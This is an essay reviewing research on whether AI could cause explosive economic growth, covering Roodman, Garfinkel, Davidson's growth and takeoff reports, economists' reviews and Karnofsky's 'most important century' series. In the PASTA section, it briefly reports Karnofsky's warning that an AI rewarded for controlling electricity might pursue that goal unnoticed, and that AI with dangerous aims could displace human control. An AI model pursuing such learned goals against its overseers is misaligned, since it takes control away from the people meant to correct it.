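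Roodman did not treat 2047 as a forecast. His equations assume that innovations spread around the world instantly. Real innovations take time to adopt, and such delays make output enormous rather than infinite. The equations also leave out natural resources, and when he added resources that the economy uses up as it grows, one simulated explosion became a collapse. He concluded that an economy in which output feeds back into every input, including technology, is unstable and could shoot up or crash. If the historical pattern did continue, he thought AI would be the most plausible cause.

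### Guesses about ancient populations

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He found very little support for it, mainly because the early figures are so poor. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. When he fitted an equation like Roodman's to population figures up to 1700, the exponent was between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range consistent with anything from no acceleration (zero) to a good deal of it. Newer series based on radiocarbon dates fitted the claim slightly worse, though Garfinkel gave a one-in-three chance that they are almost uninformative on the question.

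The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to the post, gave an example in which the case for acceleration depends almost entirely on the population estimate for the year 0. If population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate would imply 13,000-fold growth over the previous ten thousand years. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 0 is badly off, and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold growth over the earlier period, which is believable, and there is no longer evidence that growth accelerated before 1500. Christiano accepted that errors of this size were likely.

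Garfinkel leaned towards a "phase transition", in which some barrier to growth disappeared around the Industrial Revolution and growth sped up fairly quickly. His reasons come mostly from economic historians and don't depend on ancient censuses. Britain industrialised before China, which had perhaps thirty times as many people and comparable technology. This is hard to explain with a theory in which more people produce more ideas. For much of its history South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea, so bad institutions alone can hold growth far below its potential. Pre-industrial economies also got nearly all their energy from plants, burned as fuel or eaten by people and animals, which limited how much any worker could produce.

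Christiano was not persuaded. He argued that a model with several separate jumps has more adjustable parameters, so it will fit noisy data well whether or not it is true, and that the better figures since 1500 show growth rising over several centuries. Garfinkel answered that a slow transition would look the same, and that crops brought from the Americas had given population an unusual boost in that period. Roodman objected that much of the critique tested only B = 1, while any B above zero produces acceleration. Garfinkel agreed that this was fair. He concluded that the two accounts were at least comparably plausible, which is about as much as the data can support. Roodman's own test results for the nineteenth century count somewhat in favour of a jump, and he told Garfinkel that he was open to growth accelerating in episodes.

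If growth rose in jumps in the past, it could jump again. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* draws on earlier work by Hanson, who described the past as a sequence of "growth modes". On that view, growth may stay slow for longer than Roodman's curve implies and then move to a much faster mode. Garfinkel thought someone who accepted two past jumps should put the chance of at least one more above 50%. But his estimate has no deadline, and two jumps in twelve thousand years are a poor guide to the eighty years Davidson was asking about.

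### What the 2021 report loses without the ancient record

Davidson used the long record as evidence for a mechanism rather than extrapolating Roodman's curve. If feedback between population and ideas had sped up growth for thousands of years, then AI workers could plausibly restart that feedback. He knew of Garfinkel's critique and Roodman's test results, and he thought that the feedback had probably played an important part, but that important structural changes had also happened around the Industrial Revolution.

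If Garfinkel is right, the report loses most of that evidence, but its condition for accelerating growth does not change. Davidson could have derived the condition without knowing anything about growth before 1900, because it relies on the returns to research measured in the twentieth-century United States and on capital's present share of income. However, nobody could then point to a period in which a loop of this kind had clearly accelerated a real economy, and the argument would rest on equations that economists built for a period of steady growth.

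This doubt applies to Davidson's estimate of an 80% chance that suitable AI would bring explosive growth if no unforeseen bottleneck intervened. Lowering that chance to 60% would reduce the probability of AI-driven explosive growth by 2100 from 27% to about 20%.

### The economists' reviews

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University and one of Aghion's co-authors, praised the report's balance and its account of feedback loops. He agreed that growth had sped up enormously, but he considered 30% growth very unlikely. He chose not to give a probability.

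Part of Jones's objection was to Davidson's use of history. Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise, to 30%, should not be dismissed. But if early growth was 0.03%, the past rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. Jones thought the only solid fact was that growth had risen by about three percentage points. Davidson accepted that the ratio was sensitive to the early figure and relied on it less, but he replied that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's reasoning to rule out growth of 3%. That is a good answer to someone who dismisses 30% out of hand, but it gives no positive reason to expect 30%. Garfinkel's doubts about the early figures weaken the argument from the ratio further.

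Jones put more weight on bottlenecks and, like Davidson, used farming to illustrate them. In 2018 an Illinois farmer with one combine harvester brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours, yet farming's share of GDP has fallen from about half to a couple of per cent. He added that automating a task does not always allow its output to expand. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but putting more of them on the road would not get anyone across town faster and might slow everyone down by adding congestion. Faster travel would require new inventions and infrastructure, which the owners of the old equipment and the workers trained to use it would resist.

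Jones then calculated that if AI took over half of the economy's tasks and became infinitely productive at them, income per head would rise by only 50%. Davidson got a fourfold increase for the same scenario, using an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds. In his formula, Jones's result corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.37. Neither figure comes near the almost fourteenfold rise that the report's definition requires, and growth of 30% a year would exhaust a fourfold rise in about five years. To produce a fourteenfold rise in this way, AI would have to take over tasks that make up about 73% of the economy at Davidson's elasticity, and about 99% at Jones's. Davidson suggested that AI systems might move on to things people would still pay heavily for, such as much longer lives, but that assumes they can deliver them soon enough to keep growth going.

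Davidson also pointed to a way the economy could grow fast with little new infrastructure. Average world income was about $10,000 a year, while some people consumed more than $1 million. Raising everyone to that level would multiply output a hundredfold, enough for about 18 years of 30% growth. Jones replied that most countries already fail to use existing technology because of weak property rights, corruption and conflict, and that the report did not explain how AI would solve those problems. Davidson answered that skilled migrants to poor countries often earn nearly as much as they would in rich ones, so a shortage of skill must be part of the explanation, and AI could supply the skill. Catching up would count as explosive growth, which the report defines by world output, but the report's growth models do little to show that it would happen. Davidson thought political resistance would only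 delay explosive growth, since one willing region would be enough.

Jones and Davidson ended up closer than their opening positions suggest. Jones found sustained 30% growth extreme, since a century of it would multiply income about 250 billion times, but he said that a limited period of it, such as a decade, seemed more plausible. Davidson's definition requires roughly a decade.

Dietrich Vollrath, an economist at the University of Houston, was more sceptical about explosive growth in output than in productivity. He considered automated research the best argument in the report. The number of human researchers might grow by 2% a year, but if the stock of AI researchers grew by 20%, productivity could grow about ten times as fast, even with ideas getting harder to find. Asked to assume AI that could replace people in every task, he put the chance of explosive productivity growth at about 20%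 and the chance of explosive growth in GWP at effectively zero. Davidson put the chance of explosive GWP growth at 60% under a similar assumption.

Vollrath's first reason for separating the two was that people might use higher productivity to work less. If real wages rose by 10% a year, someone who started work at 21 could retire by 35. Davidson replied that robots would be doing the work by then, so shorter hours need not reduce output. Vollrath agreed that this was probably right eventually, but he doubted it would happen within 50 to 100 years. He also thought people might choose to own fewer machines.

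Vollrath's second reason was limited demand. People want a mixture of goods, and they don't buy a dozen refrigerators just because refrigerators have become cheap. If productivity doubles every year in one product and never improves in another, spending shifts to the second and overall productivity growth falls towards zero. Davidson suggested that demand might keep growing in military competition and medical research. Vollrath accepted both examples, and also that billions of poor people could absorb a great deal of output before demand became a limit. Later in the exchange, he conceded that productivity might not level off until it reached a hundred or a thousand times its present level. That would leave room for well over ten years of 30% growth, so his estimate of zero probability looks too confident, although spending would start shifting towards slow-growing services long before productivity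 levelled off.

Vollrath also thought the report assumed by default that past acceleration would continue and asked sceptics to explain why it would stop. He gave the example of his daughter, who tripled her weight in her first year and would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18 if she had kept growing at that rate. Davidson said he had meant to compare two possible defaults, and he reworded the abstract. He later acknowledged that two reviewers gave explosive growth much lower probabilities than he did. He still disagreed with them, but considered their reviews more positive overall than a critic had claimed.

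Another economist, who spent about seven hours on the material, was more sympathetic and saw a real chance of explosive growth for a few decades, but doubted it would last because people can consume only so much in a lifetime. The reviewer took $4 billion a year as a rough upper limit, based on the growth of Bill Gates's fortune, and calculated that 30% growth would bring the average person to that level in about 46 years. Davidson replied that better technology might keep raising the limit.

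Korinek, who also reviewed the report, suggested that a virtual economy of AI systems might grow by 30% a year while the human economy it interacted with did not. Davidson called the possibility intriguing, and told Jones that growth in what AI systems and robots consume could plausibly last longer than growth in human consumption. Limits on how much people want to consume would not restrain such an economy, but it could also grow explosively without making people much richer.

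## Karnofsky's "most important century" series

Karnofsky used Davidson's findings almost immediately, in a series of essays he published on his blog, Cold Takes, in the summer of 2021. He argued that the 21st century could be the most important in human history. In his roadmap to the essays, *"Most important century" series*, he wrote that the most likely cause was advanced AI leading to explosive growth and scientific progress. He did not know whether the outcome would be good or bad, but he thought people alive now might be able to influence it.

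Karnofsky claimed almost no originality for the series. Its summary page on Cold Takes, *The "most important century" blog post series*, credits years of conversation and the research of Open Philanthropy's staff, especially Cotra and Davidson. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalled "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad" as an early summary of the hypotheses that the research team was investigating. Karnofsky joined hypotheses of this kind into one argument for a general audience. He told readers that he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy at the time.

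### The argument and its sources

The argument runs through about a dozen posts and several supplements. It comes down to six premises and a conclusion:

1. Humanity, or something descended from it, could eventually build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Karnofsky argues for this himself, and it rests on neither Davidson's report nor its companions.
2. If a technology allowed extra output to produce extra minds, growth and innovation would accelerate enormously. This premise rests on Davidson's 2021 report, with Roodman's curve as historical support.
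3. AI that automated the human work behind science and technology would be such a technology. Here Karnofsky combines Davidson's growth theory with his own account of how developers might train this kind of AI.
4. Someone will probably build it this century (about two chances in three). The main support is Cotra's report on biological anchors. A survey of AI researchers points the same way, and Davidson's earlier report on semi-informative priors gives a lower figure.
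5. Soon afterwards, humans as we know them would stop being the main force in world events (at least 50%, if the AI arrives). Karnofsky relies on his own essays about simulated people and, for AI with dangerous aims, on Carlsmith's report and a guest post by Cotra.
6. Whatever took their place could make its civilisation stable for billions of years (at least 50%, if the previous step happens). No full report supports this premise, only informal notes that the physicist Jess Riedel wrote while working at Open Philanthropy.

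Conclusion: Karnofsky gives this century a 15–30% chance of being the most important of all.

The range reflects two meanings of "most important", which Karnofsky separates in an appendix to the collected Cold Takes edition of *The Most Important Century*. In the weaker sense, this century is humanity's last chance to shape the handover to something else. Two thirds times one half gives 33%. In the stronger sense, the handover also determines the character of a galaxy-wide civilisation, which halves the figure to 17%.

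Four of the posts cite Davidson's growth report directly. *The Duplicator* reproduces the report's chart of steady and accelerating growth and refers readers to the report for a detailed defence of the claim that a complete feedback loop makes growth accelerate. Karnofsky's post on the burden of proof quotes the report's conclusion that "the possibilities for long-run growth are wide open". In *AI Timelines*, he lists the report among his main sources and says economists had reviewed it. *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, cites it for the claim that most mainstream growth models imply explosive growth once AI can do all the work of research and production.

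Davidson gave AI of the right kind a 60% chance of causing explosive growth, allowing for possible bottlenecks and doubts about the theory, but none of these citations uses that figure. Karnofsky's chain of percentages has no separate step for the risk that such AI would not cause explosive growth. Unless his 50% for the handover already allows for that risk, including Davidson's 60% lowers the two results from 33% and 17% to 20% and 10%. On the summary page, Karnofsky goes further than his source, writing that standard growth models imply infinite productivity this century if a technology fully automates innovation. Davidson's models give that result only for some values of the returns to research, and they can take a long time to reach it.

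Karnofsky also said that the reviews of Open Philanthropy's reports contained significant disagreements but did not show that any report contradicted a clear expert consensus. This description is fair, but it leaves out that Benjamin Jones considered 30% growth very unlikely and that Vollrath put its probability at effectively zero.

### Why 2% growth cannot last

Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* that the steady growth of the modern economy is a brief exception. Most people's doubts about explosive growth start from that steadiness. World output climbs smoothly on a chart that starts in 1950, but on a chart that starts in 5000 BCE, the line turns nearly vertical at the end.

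To show how brief the exception must be, Karnofsky supposes that growth continues at 2% a year, roughly the pace of the richest economies. Output then doubles every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it is about 3×10^70 times its present size. The galaxy contains at most 5.4×10^69 atoms, based on a high estimate of its mass divided by the mass of a hydrogen atom, so each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's. Nobody could fetch more matter from other galaxies, since even light travels only 8,200 light-years in that time. Energy would limit growth sooner. In a similar calculation that Karnofsky takes from another writer, energy use growing at 2.3% a year would match the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

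Some readers objected that economic value could keep growing without using up more matter, since people could keep finding better things to do with the same atoms. In the collected edition, Karnofsky answered by supposing that every atom in the galaxy could be a person enjoying a year in which each second was worth as much as the world's current annual output. At 2% growth, the economy would reach that total in about 9,150 years. (He gives a year ten times too many seconds, but correcting this makes the date only a little over a century earlier.) After another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to be 20 billion times better. He did not claim to have proved this impossible, but he saw no good reason to expect it from a trend only a couple of centuries old.

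That leaves stagnation, explosion or collapse. An explosion would reach the same limits much sooner, within about 250 years if output doubled every year and within 20 if it doubled every month. Science seems to have followed a similar path to the economy. In Isaac Asimov's chronology of discovery, which begins four million years ago, 553 of the 654 pages cover the period after 1500, although Karnofsky concedes that such books may favour recent events.

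The arithmetic is correct, and it removes one reason for treating steady growth as the normal state of an economy. It is much less informative about the next eighty years, because the present rate could end in any of the next 82 centuries, through either a slow decline or an explosion. To narrow the range from the next ten thousand years to this century, Karnofsky uses Roodman's curve to project past acceleration forward, and Garfinkel's doubts about the ancient data apply to that step.

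If growth rose in separate jumps, Karnofsky falls back on Hanson's extrapolation from earlier jumps, which suggests that within about a century the economy will enter a new mode of growth and double every two weeks or faster. He admits in Cold Takes that there are no strong reasons to expect future jumps to follow the pattern of past ones. His theoretical case for acceleration, taken from Davidson, does not depend on either reading of history.

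### Copying minds

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky (2021) explained that theory without mentioning AI for most of the essay. He used a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes identical copies of people. A copy of an adult is also an adult, with all of the original's skills. A company could employ many copies of its chief executive, and copies of one outstanding biologist could run every experiment the original had no time for, or learn physics.

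Copies matter for growth because money can buy them. Extra output can therefore lead to extra people, as it did before the demographic transition, but without the twenty years it takes to raise a child. In a footnote to the essay, Karnofsky gives an example in which a hundred people each produce one unit per year. Every ten units of output pay for one new copy, and the hundred people have five ideas a year, which together raise productivity by 5%.

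If the number of ideas rises in step with the number of people, output in this economy grows by about 15% in the first year. Growth passes 30% a year in the ninth year, and output more than doubles in the fifteenth. The example assumes that the thousandth idea raises productivity as much as the first, so it leaves out the problem that most of the growth literature deals with, which is that ideas get harder to find. If they get harder to find at the rate Bloom and his co-authors estimated for the American economy, growth still accelerates, but it doesn't pass 30% until the twenty-first year. Growth still accelerates because copies are the only input, so no shortage of land, energy or machines slows production. In Davidson's terms, α is 1, and any improvement in technology makes growth faster.

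The duplicator therefore illustrates the feedback well but is a poor guide to its speed. Its growth also starts at 15% a year because a copy pays for itself in ten years. If a copy cost a hundred years of output, initial growth would be much slower.

Karnofsky moved from the duplicator to "digital people", detailed simulations of human minds running on computers. In the Cold Takes post *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, he argued that they would have a stronger effect than the duplicator because they could also run faster, perhaps by a factor of thousands or millions. Some could do a task and then retire to a slow, cheap and pleasant virtual life. Nobody knows how to build digital people, so the series still needed a technology that could plausibly arrive within decades.

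### From output to automated science

Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, proposed a kind of AI he called PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", meaning any system or collection of systems that can do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He chose the name partly to avoid arguments about whether AI has "general" intelligence, since something narrower might be enough.

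Karnofsky sketched how developers might build an AI that could advance science using the methods of 2021. In principle, it could learn science as AlphaZero learned chess, by trial and error. It would read papers, design experiments and plan factories, and human judges would score how much each action advanced science. Karnofsky considered this wildly impractical as it stood. He expected developers to train separate systems to write papers, check them for errors and judge their originality, and then others to manage the work. AI that had acquired general skills, such as learning from textbooks, could then learn a science about as efficiently as a student does.

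Once such systems could find cheaper ways to make more of themselves, their ideas would lead to more AI, which would produce further ideas. Karnofsky thought systems no better than people at research would be enough for this if there were enough of them, without any AI rewriting itself into something far beyond human intelligence. He also warned that developers might not understand what goals their systems had learned. An AI rewarded whenever it gained control of more electricity might come to pursue electricity for its own sake, and its makers might not notice until it was powerful.

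PASTA covers less work than Davidson's "virtual worker" because it only has to advance science and technology. Automating research alone would leave Davidson's feedback loop too weak to accelerate growth if Bloom and his co-authors' pessimistic estimate of research productivity is right. Karnofsky still wrote that PASTA would probably be enough, citing Davidson's appendix on diminishing returns. That holds if PASTA can also invent the robots and other systems that replace workers elsewhere, and if companies can build them quickly.

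Karnofsky's conclusion may not require explosive growth. People could lose control of events to AI, or begin to create digital people, while the world economy grew by well under 30% a year. The conclusion does require much faster progress in a few technologies. In his later Cold Takes post on full automation, Karnofsky suggested that computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes might be enough. Measured output might rise slowly at first if most spending went on haircuts, housing and care.

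Faster research could bring rapid progress without explosive growth. Suppose that technology now improves by 1% a year and that PASTA causes a single hundredfold increase in research effort. Under the same pessimistic estimate of the returns to research, with no duplication of effort, the next ten years would produce about 110 years of progress at the old pace. Technology would improve by an average of about 12% a year, far below Davidson's threshold. The pace would decline, returning to 1% about 32 years after the increase. If researchers duplicated much of each other's work (λ = 0.5), with φ set to fit the same data, the first decade would still produce about 60 years of progress at the old pace.

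A century of progress in a decade might well be enough for the weaker meaning of "most important century", since a hundred years separate the first radio broadcasts from modern AI. It would probably not be enough to settle the galaxy. Basing the argument on faster science instead of explosive growth makes it depend less on what people want to buy, which was Vollrath's main concern. But slow experiments remain a problem, because the calculation assumes that laboratories, clinical trials and factories keep up with a hundredfold increase in research effort.

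### The probabilities for transformative AI

Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", and used PASTA as his main example. He put its probability at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He set out the forecasts behind these figures in *AI Timelines*.

| Forecast | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
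|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky | over 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |

Cotra's framework influenced Karnofsky most. He used it to decide which probabilities would be hard to defend rather than to predict a particular year, because it leaves out factors that will certainly matter, such as whether developers can assemble suitable training data. Cotra estimated that by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain on very demanding tasks, and that by 2100 they could afford as much computation as all animal brains have performed in the history of evolution. Karnofsky therefore said he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. He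 would normally take that to mean a probability of 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% because the claim was so unusual.

Karnofsky could sympathise with anyone who said 25% or 75% for 2060, and with anything from one third to 90% for 2100. With one third for 2100, his estimate of the chance that this is the most important century falls to about 17% in the weaker sense and 8% in the stronger. Those chances are still high enough to justify the attention he was asking for, so his practical conclusion depends little on the exact figures.

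The survey asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while Davidson's report was about artificial general intelligence. Karnofsky argued that anything meeting either definition would be at least as capable as PASTA, so these forecasts should, if anything, be too late for PASTA. But he later acknowledged that the researchers surveyed might have had something less complete in mind than the wording implied, and a slightly less complete system could have a far smaller effect. His own definition is also too loose to test, because two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether the future had become qualitatively different. By contrast, statisticians could check Davidson's criterion of 30% growth for ten years.

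### The burden of proof

Karnofsky had resisted the idea for years because it sounded too wild. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky (2021) tried to explain this reaction. He concluded that people who find a claim too wild usually have in mind a simple view that makes it very unlikely. For example, someone who says a new company will be the next Google has to explain why it differs from the millions of companies that were not. He then went through several such views to see how low a starting probability each implied.

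The most damaging objection was that only one of many centuries can be the most important. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on the definition of "human". If the future is as long as the past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, as Karnofsky thinks it could, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

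The philosopher William MacAskill made an argument of this kind in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, though he asked about the most influential people rather than the most important century. His practical question was whether people who want to do good should spend their resources now or save them for a time when they could achieve more. He cited the low starting probability and also argued that later generations will know more, so they may be better placed to influence the long-run future.

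Karnofsky replied that this century is not a random draw, because if civilisation lasts for billions of years, people alive today are among the very first, and early periods are more likely to decide what follows. He suggested a 10% chance that a galaxy-wide civilisation will begin within the next hundred centuries, which gives each century about 1 chance in 1,000. That is still 150 to 300 times lower than his own estimate for this century. He tried to close the gap by pointing to the unusual speed of recent growth and the short history of AI, which began as a field in 1956. Because the field is so young and investment is rising so fast, the coming decades will contain a large share of all the effort ever put into AI. Davidson's estimate of 20% by 2100 rests on this reasoning.

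Carrying the 20% figure through the remaining steps of Karnofsky's argument gives a 5% chance that this is the most important century in the stronger sense. That is fifty times the 1 in 1,000 he got by counting centuries. Both the 5% and the 1 in 1,000 are meant to be estimates made before considering any detailed evidence about AI. Karnofsky does not say how to combine them, and the size of the burden of proof depends largely on which one a reader starts from. A decent reason to prefer the 5% estimate is that it uses more relevant information. But that information covers only the arrival of AI, and he has the least evidence for the later steps.

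Karnofsky's reply mostly doesn't address MacAskill's point about knowledge, because the transition could happen this century and people could still have little idea how to improve it. He comes close to saying this on the summary page, where he writes that many possible actions might make things better or worse and that it is hard to tell which. He therefore ends the series with a "call to vigilance" instead of a call to action.

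A transformative century also need not be the most important one. Several more upheavals as large as the Industrial Revolution might follow before civilisation became stable, and any of them could matter more. Karnofsky accepts this in the appendix on his definitions, noting that digital people in 2080 might think they were living in the most important decade, and their successors might say the same of a single day. He chose the phrase mainly as a wake-up call, and would consider the series right in substance even if some later event proved more important.

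The other simple views troubled him less. Generations of steady economic growth made him sceptical of transformative AI before 2036 in particular, but he thought Davidson's and Roodman's work showed that steady growth was no reason to dismiss it this century. He answered the common complaint that researchers have always promised human-level AI within a few years by citing an Open Philanthropy review, which found that such optimism had peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that later writers had exaggerated it. He also thought it dangerous to reject every claim that lacks an expert consensus or sounds grandiose, because people who really did live in the most important century would then be certain to miss it. This is a good argument against dismissing the idea outright, but it does not help anyone choose between a probability of 2% and one of 20%.

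### Objections to the growth argument

Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who writes about reducing suffering, challenged the series' economic premise in *Some Reasons Not to Expect a Growth Explosion* (2021). He pointed out that most economists do not expect explosive growth, that world economic growth has been slower since its peak in the 1960s, and that progress in computer hardware has slowed. He also argued that many important technologies cannot become ten times more efficient. A large electric motor already turns more than 90% of its electricity into motion, so even a perfect design would be only slightly more efficient.

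The slowdown is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson's theory also predicts slowing growth until machines can replace people. His criticisms of the survey of economists weaken that part of Vinding's case. The argument about limits on efficiency is harder to answer. An economy can still expand by building more motors, as Davidson argued, but this growth depends on materials, energy and construction time, and Karnofsky says very little about them in his essays.

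In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, another philosopher, criticised the related claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than any human. He argued that this requires fast growth to continue for a long time, and gave reasons to expect that growth to slow: good ideas get harder to find, a single slow component can hold back the rest, and computing hardware faces physical and financial limits. Large increases in computing power may also produce only modest increases in intelligence. He thought such a strong claim needed equally strong evidence, which its supporters had not supplied.

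Part of this objection does not apply to Karnofsky's argument, which requires only a very large number of AI systems as good as human researchers. Even if intelligence rises slowly with computing power, developers could still run more copies. The rest applies fully, because more copies help only if adding researchers speeds up research, and falling research productivity and slow components call that into question. Davidson's condition for accelerating growth partly answers the point about research productivity, but not the one about slow components.

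Karnofsky and Thorstad also disagree about where the debate should start. Thorstad treats sustained acceleration as an extraordinary claim. Karnofsky thinks almost any view of the long-run future is extraordinary, including the view that growth will stay at 2%. He is right that 2% growth for ten thousand years would be extraordinary, but it is an ordinary expectation for the next eighty. A forecast of acceleration this century should therefore need evidence strong enough to outweigh that expectation.

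### What Karnofsky kept and what he conceded

After the first reactions to the series, Karnofsky wrote two supplementary posts on its weakest points, both now in the Cold Takes collection. One was about "lock-in", the premise that a future society could stay fixed for billions of years. Past societies changed partly because rulers died, populations changed, and governments could not watch everyone. Karnofsky argued that digital people need not age, and that whoever ran their computers could monitor them completely and restore an earlier state whenever something changed. Hanson objected on his blog that competition between societies would continue to force change. Karnofsky agreed that technology might not remove this source of instability, but replied that the first developer of PASTA might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead, that the major powers might divide up space by agreement,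 or that settlements might be easier to defend than to attack.

Karnofsky did not estimate how likely each of these possibilities is, and he described his treatment of the subject as thin. He was willing to drop the premise if necessary. Without it, this century could still be humanity's last chance to shape the transition to a world that humans no longer run.

Since then he has put less emphasis on growth figures. In Cold Takes' guide to his writing on AI, he still calls the series the core of that work and describes its central point as an "explosive acceleration in the rate of progress", without giving a growth rate for world output. He later joined the AI company Anthropic, where he works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling the risks of more capable models. *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*, an August 2025 podcast episode named after the series,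 covered his views on the limits to exponential growth and the risks of advanced technology.

His larger concession was about full automation, which he called the weakest point of all. AI might do 99% of the work of science while the last 1% still held back progress. People might have to run the experiments that AI proposed, or AI might run them itself but have to wait for regulators. Even with no tasks left to people, AI might have to wait for the experiments to finish. Karnofsky agreed that the series' argument depended on extreme levels of automation, with at most a small set of tasks left to people, and that he had not explained how AI would reach them. He expected closer study to support him, partly because only a few industries might need full automation and partly because the people on his side had seemed better informed in conversation. He admitted that this reasoning was less reliable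 than a detailed account of which activities AI could automate, and hoped that somebody would eventually produce one.

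## The 2023 compute-centric model of takeoff

The 2021 report compared an economy that depends on human workers with one in which machines have replaced them, but it did not estimate how long the transition would take. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated how many years would pass between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His model simulates investment, chip design, algorithms and the wider economy together, and its median estimate is about three years.

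### What the three years measure

In this model, a cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that happens in a worker's brain. A plumber's decision about which pipe to cut counts, but the cutting does not. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. Labour receives about half of a world GDP of roughly $100 trillion, so AI that could take over 20% of that work would be worth about $10 trillion a year. He thought, based on estimates of the size of the AI market, that AI at the time could take over less than 1%.

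He admits that starting at 20% is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as driverless cars, might account for 5%, while at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

By Davidson's definition, AI "could automate" a task if using it would be profitable, if firms that made it a priority could make the necessary changes within a year, and if there were enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. Firms don't actually have to use the AI, so the full *Takeoff speeds report* separates a takeoff in AI's capabilities from a takeoff in its effects on the world. Regulation might delay the effects for decades, or firms might adopt better AI faster than they adopted earlier versions, so that the effects arrive more suddenly than the capabilities did. Davidson thought the effects probably mattered more but were harder to forecast. His three-year figure refers to capabilities,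 whereas his 2021 definition of explosive growth refers to output.

### Effective compute and the size of the gap

Developers produce an AI system in a training run, whose size they measure in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. Better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations. Davidson combines computing power and algorithms in a quantity called effective compute:

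effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

"Software" means the efficiency of the algorithms, with 2020 as the baseline. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, each operation counts as ten.

Davidson uses the term AGI for AI that could do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He makes the strong assumption that developers could have trained it with 2020 algorithms, given enough computing power. His best guess is that this would have taken 10^36 operations, while the largest training run he cites used about 3×10^24. On this view, better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train AGI but never achieve anything that more computing power could not have achieved.

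He guesses that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would need 10^32 operations. The gap between the two milestones is then a factor of 10^4, and the length of takeoff depends on how fast developers cross it. They would take four years if the effective compute of the largest training run grew tenfold each year, and two years if it grew a hundredfold.

The evidence for the size of the gap is weak, as Davidson says. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 with about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% to 100%. That suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Comparing human brain sizes suggests a much smaller gap. A 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 extra IQ points. If each further 10% added as much, a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points, which seems enough to get from one milestone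 to the other. Depending on how brain size translates into training compute, this implies a gap of one or two orders of magnitude.

The gap could also be small because firms find it difficult to hand over only part of a job, so AI might be nearly good enough to do everything before it could profitably take over 20%. It could be large if AI can learn the easier 20% from exercises that last a few seconds but the rest only from exercises that last months, each of which takes far more compute. Davidson also thought a training run 300 times larger than the largest so far would not have reached the 20% milestone, which limits the gap to nine orders of magnitude. (He derives a limit of 7.5 from the largest existing run alone, but his own figures give 11.5.) He settled on four, but considered anything from one to eight plausible.

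The comparison with brains deserves the least weight. Davidson notes that AI can be far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others, so it may take over a lot of work long before it can do all of it. That favours a wider gap than differences between people would suggest.

### How the loop works

Each step of the simulation starts with the effective compute of the largest training run, which sets the share of tasks that AI can do. That share determines how much AI adds to economic output and to research on chips and algorithms. Higher output pays for more computing and research makes the computing more productive, so the next step starts with more effective compute.

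In the model, human investment drives the initial acceleration. Davidson expected companies and governments to "wake up" to the value of AI once it could take over about 6% of cognitive tasks. World spending on computing would then double about every three years, and research spending would also grow faster. Developers would quickly increase the share of the world's chips used in their largest training run until they reached a limit.

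For research, Davidson uses the semi-endogenous growth theory of the 2021 report, written in terms of cumulative effort. If S is the level of software and Q is all the research effort so far, then

S ∝ Q^r, which gives g_S = r × g_Q

where g stands for a growth rate. He estimates that r is about 1.25 for software, so each doubling of cumulative research produces 1.25 doublings in the efficiency of algorithms. For hardware r is about 5. If researchers never duplicated each other's work, r would equal 1/(1−φ), where φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. The hardware figure then corresponds to φ = 0.8, as Moore's Law had suggested in 2021, and the software figure to φ = 0.2. By comparison, the estimate that Bloom and his co-authors made for the American economy gives an r of only 0.32, so Davidson was assuming that research on AI pays off much better than research in general. (The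 full model also includes a penalty for duplication.)

The equation produces both acceleration and diminishing returns. Suppose research effort has long grown by 25% a year, so that the cumulative total equals four years of effort at the current rate. Software then improves by about 31% a year. If AI suddenly made research four times as productive, software's growth rate would jump to 125%. But the cumulative total would also rise much faster, so the growth rate would fall to about 75% after one year and 57% after two, on its way back to 31%. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over a growing share of the work, or if the number of AI researchers grows fast enough to more than offset the diminishing returns.

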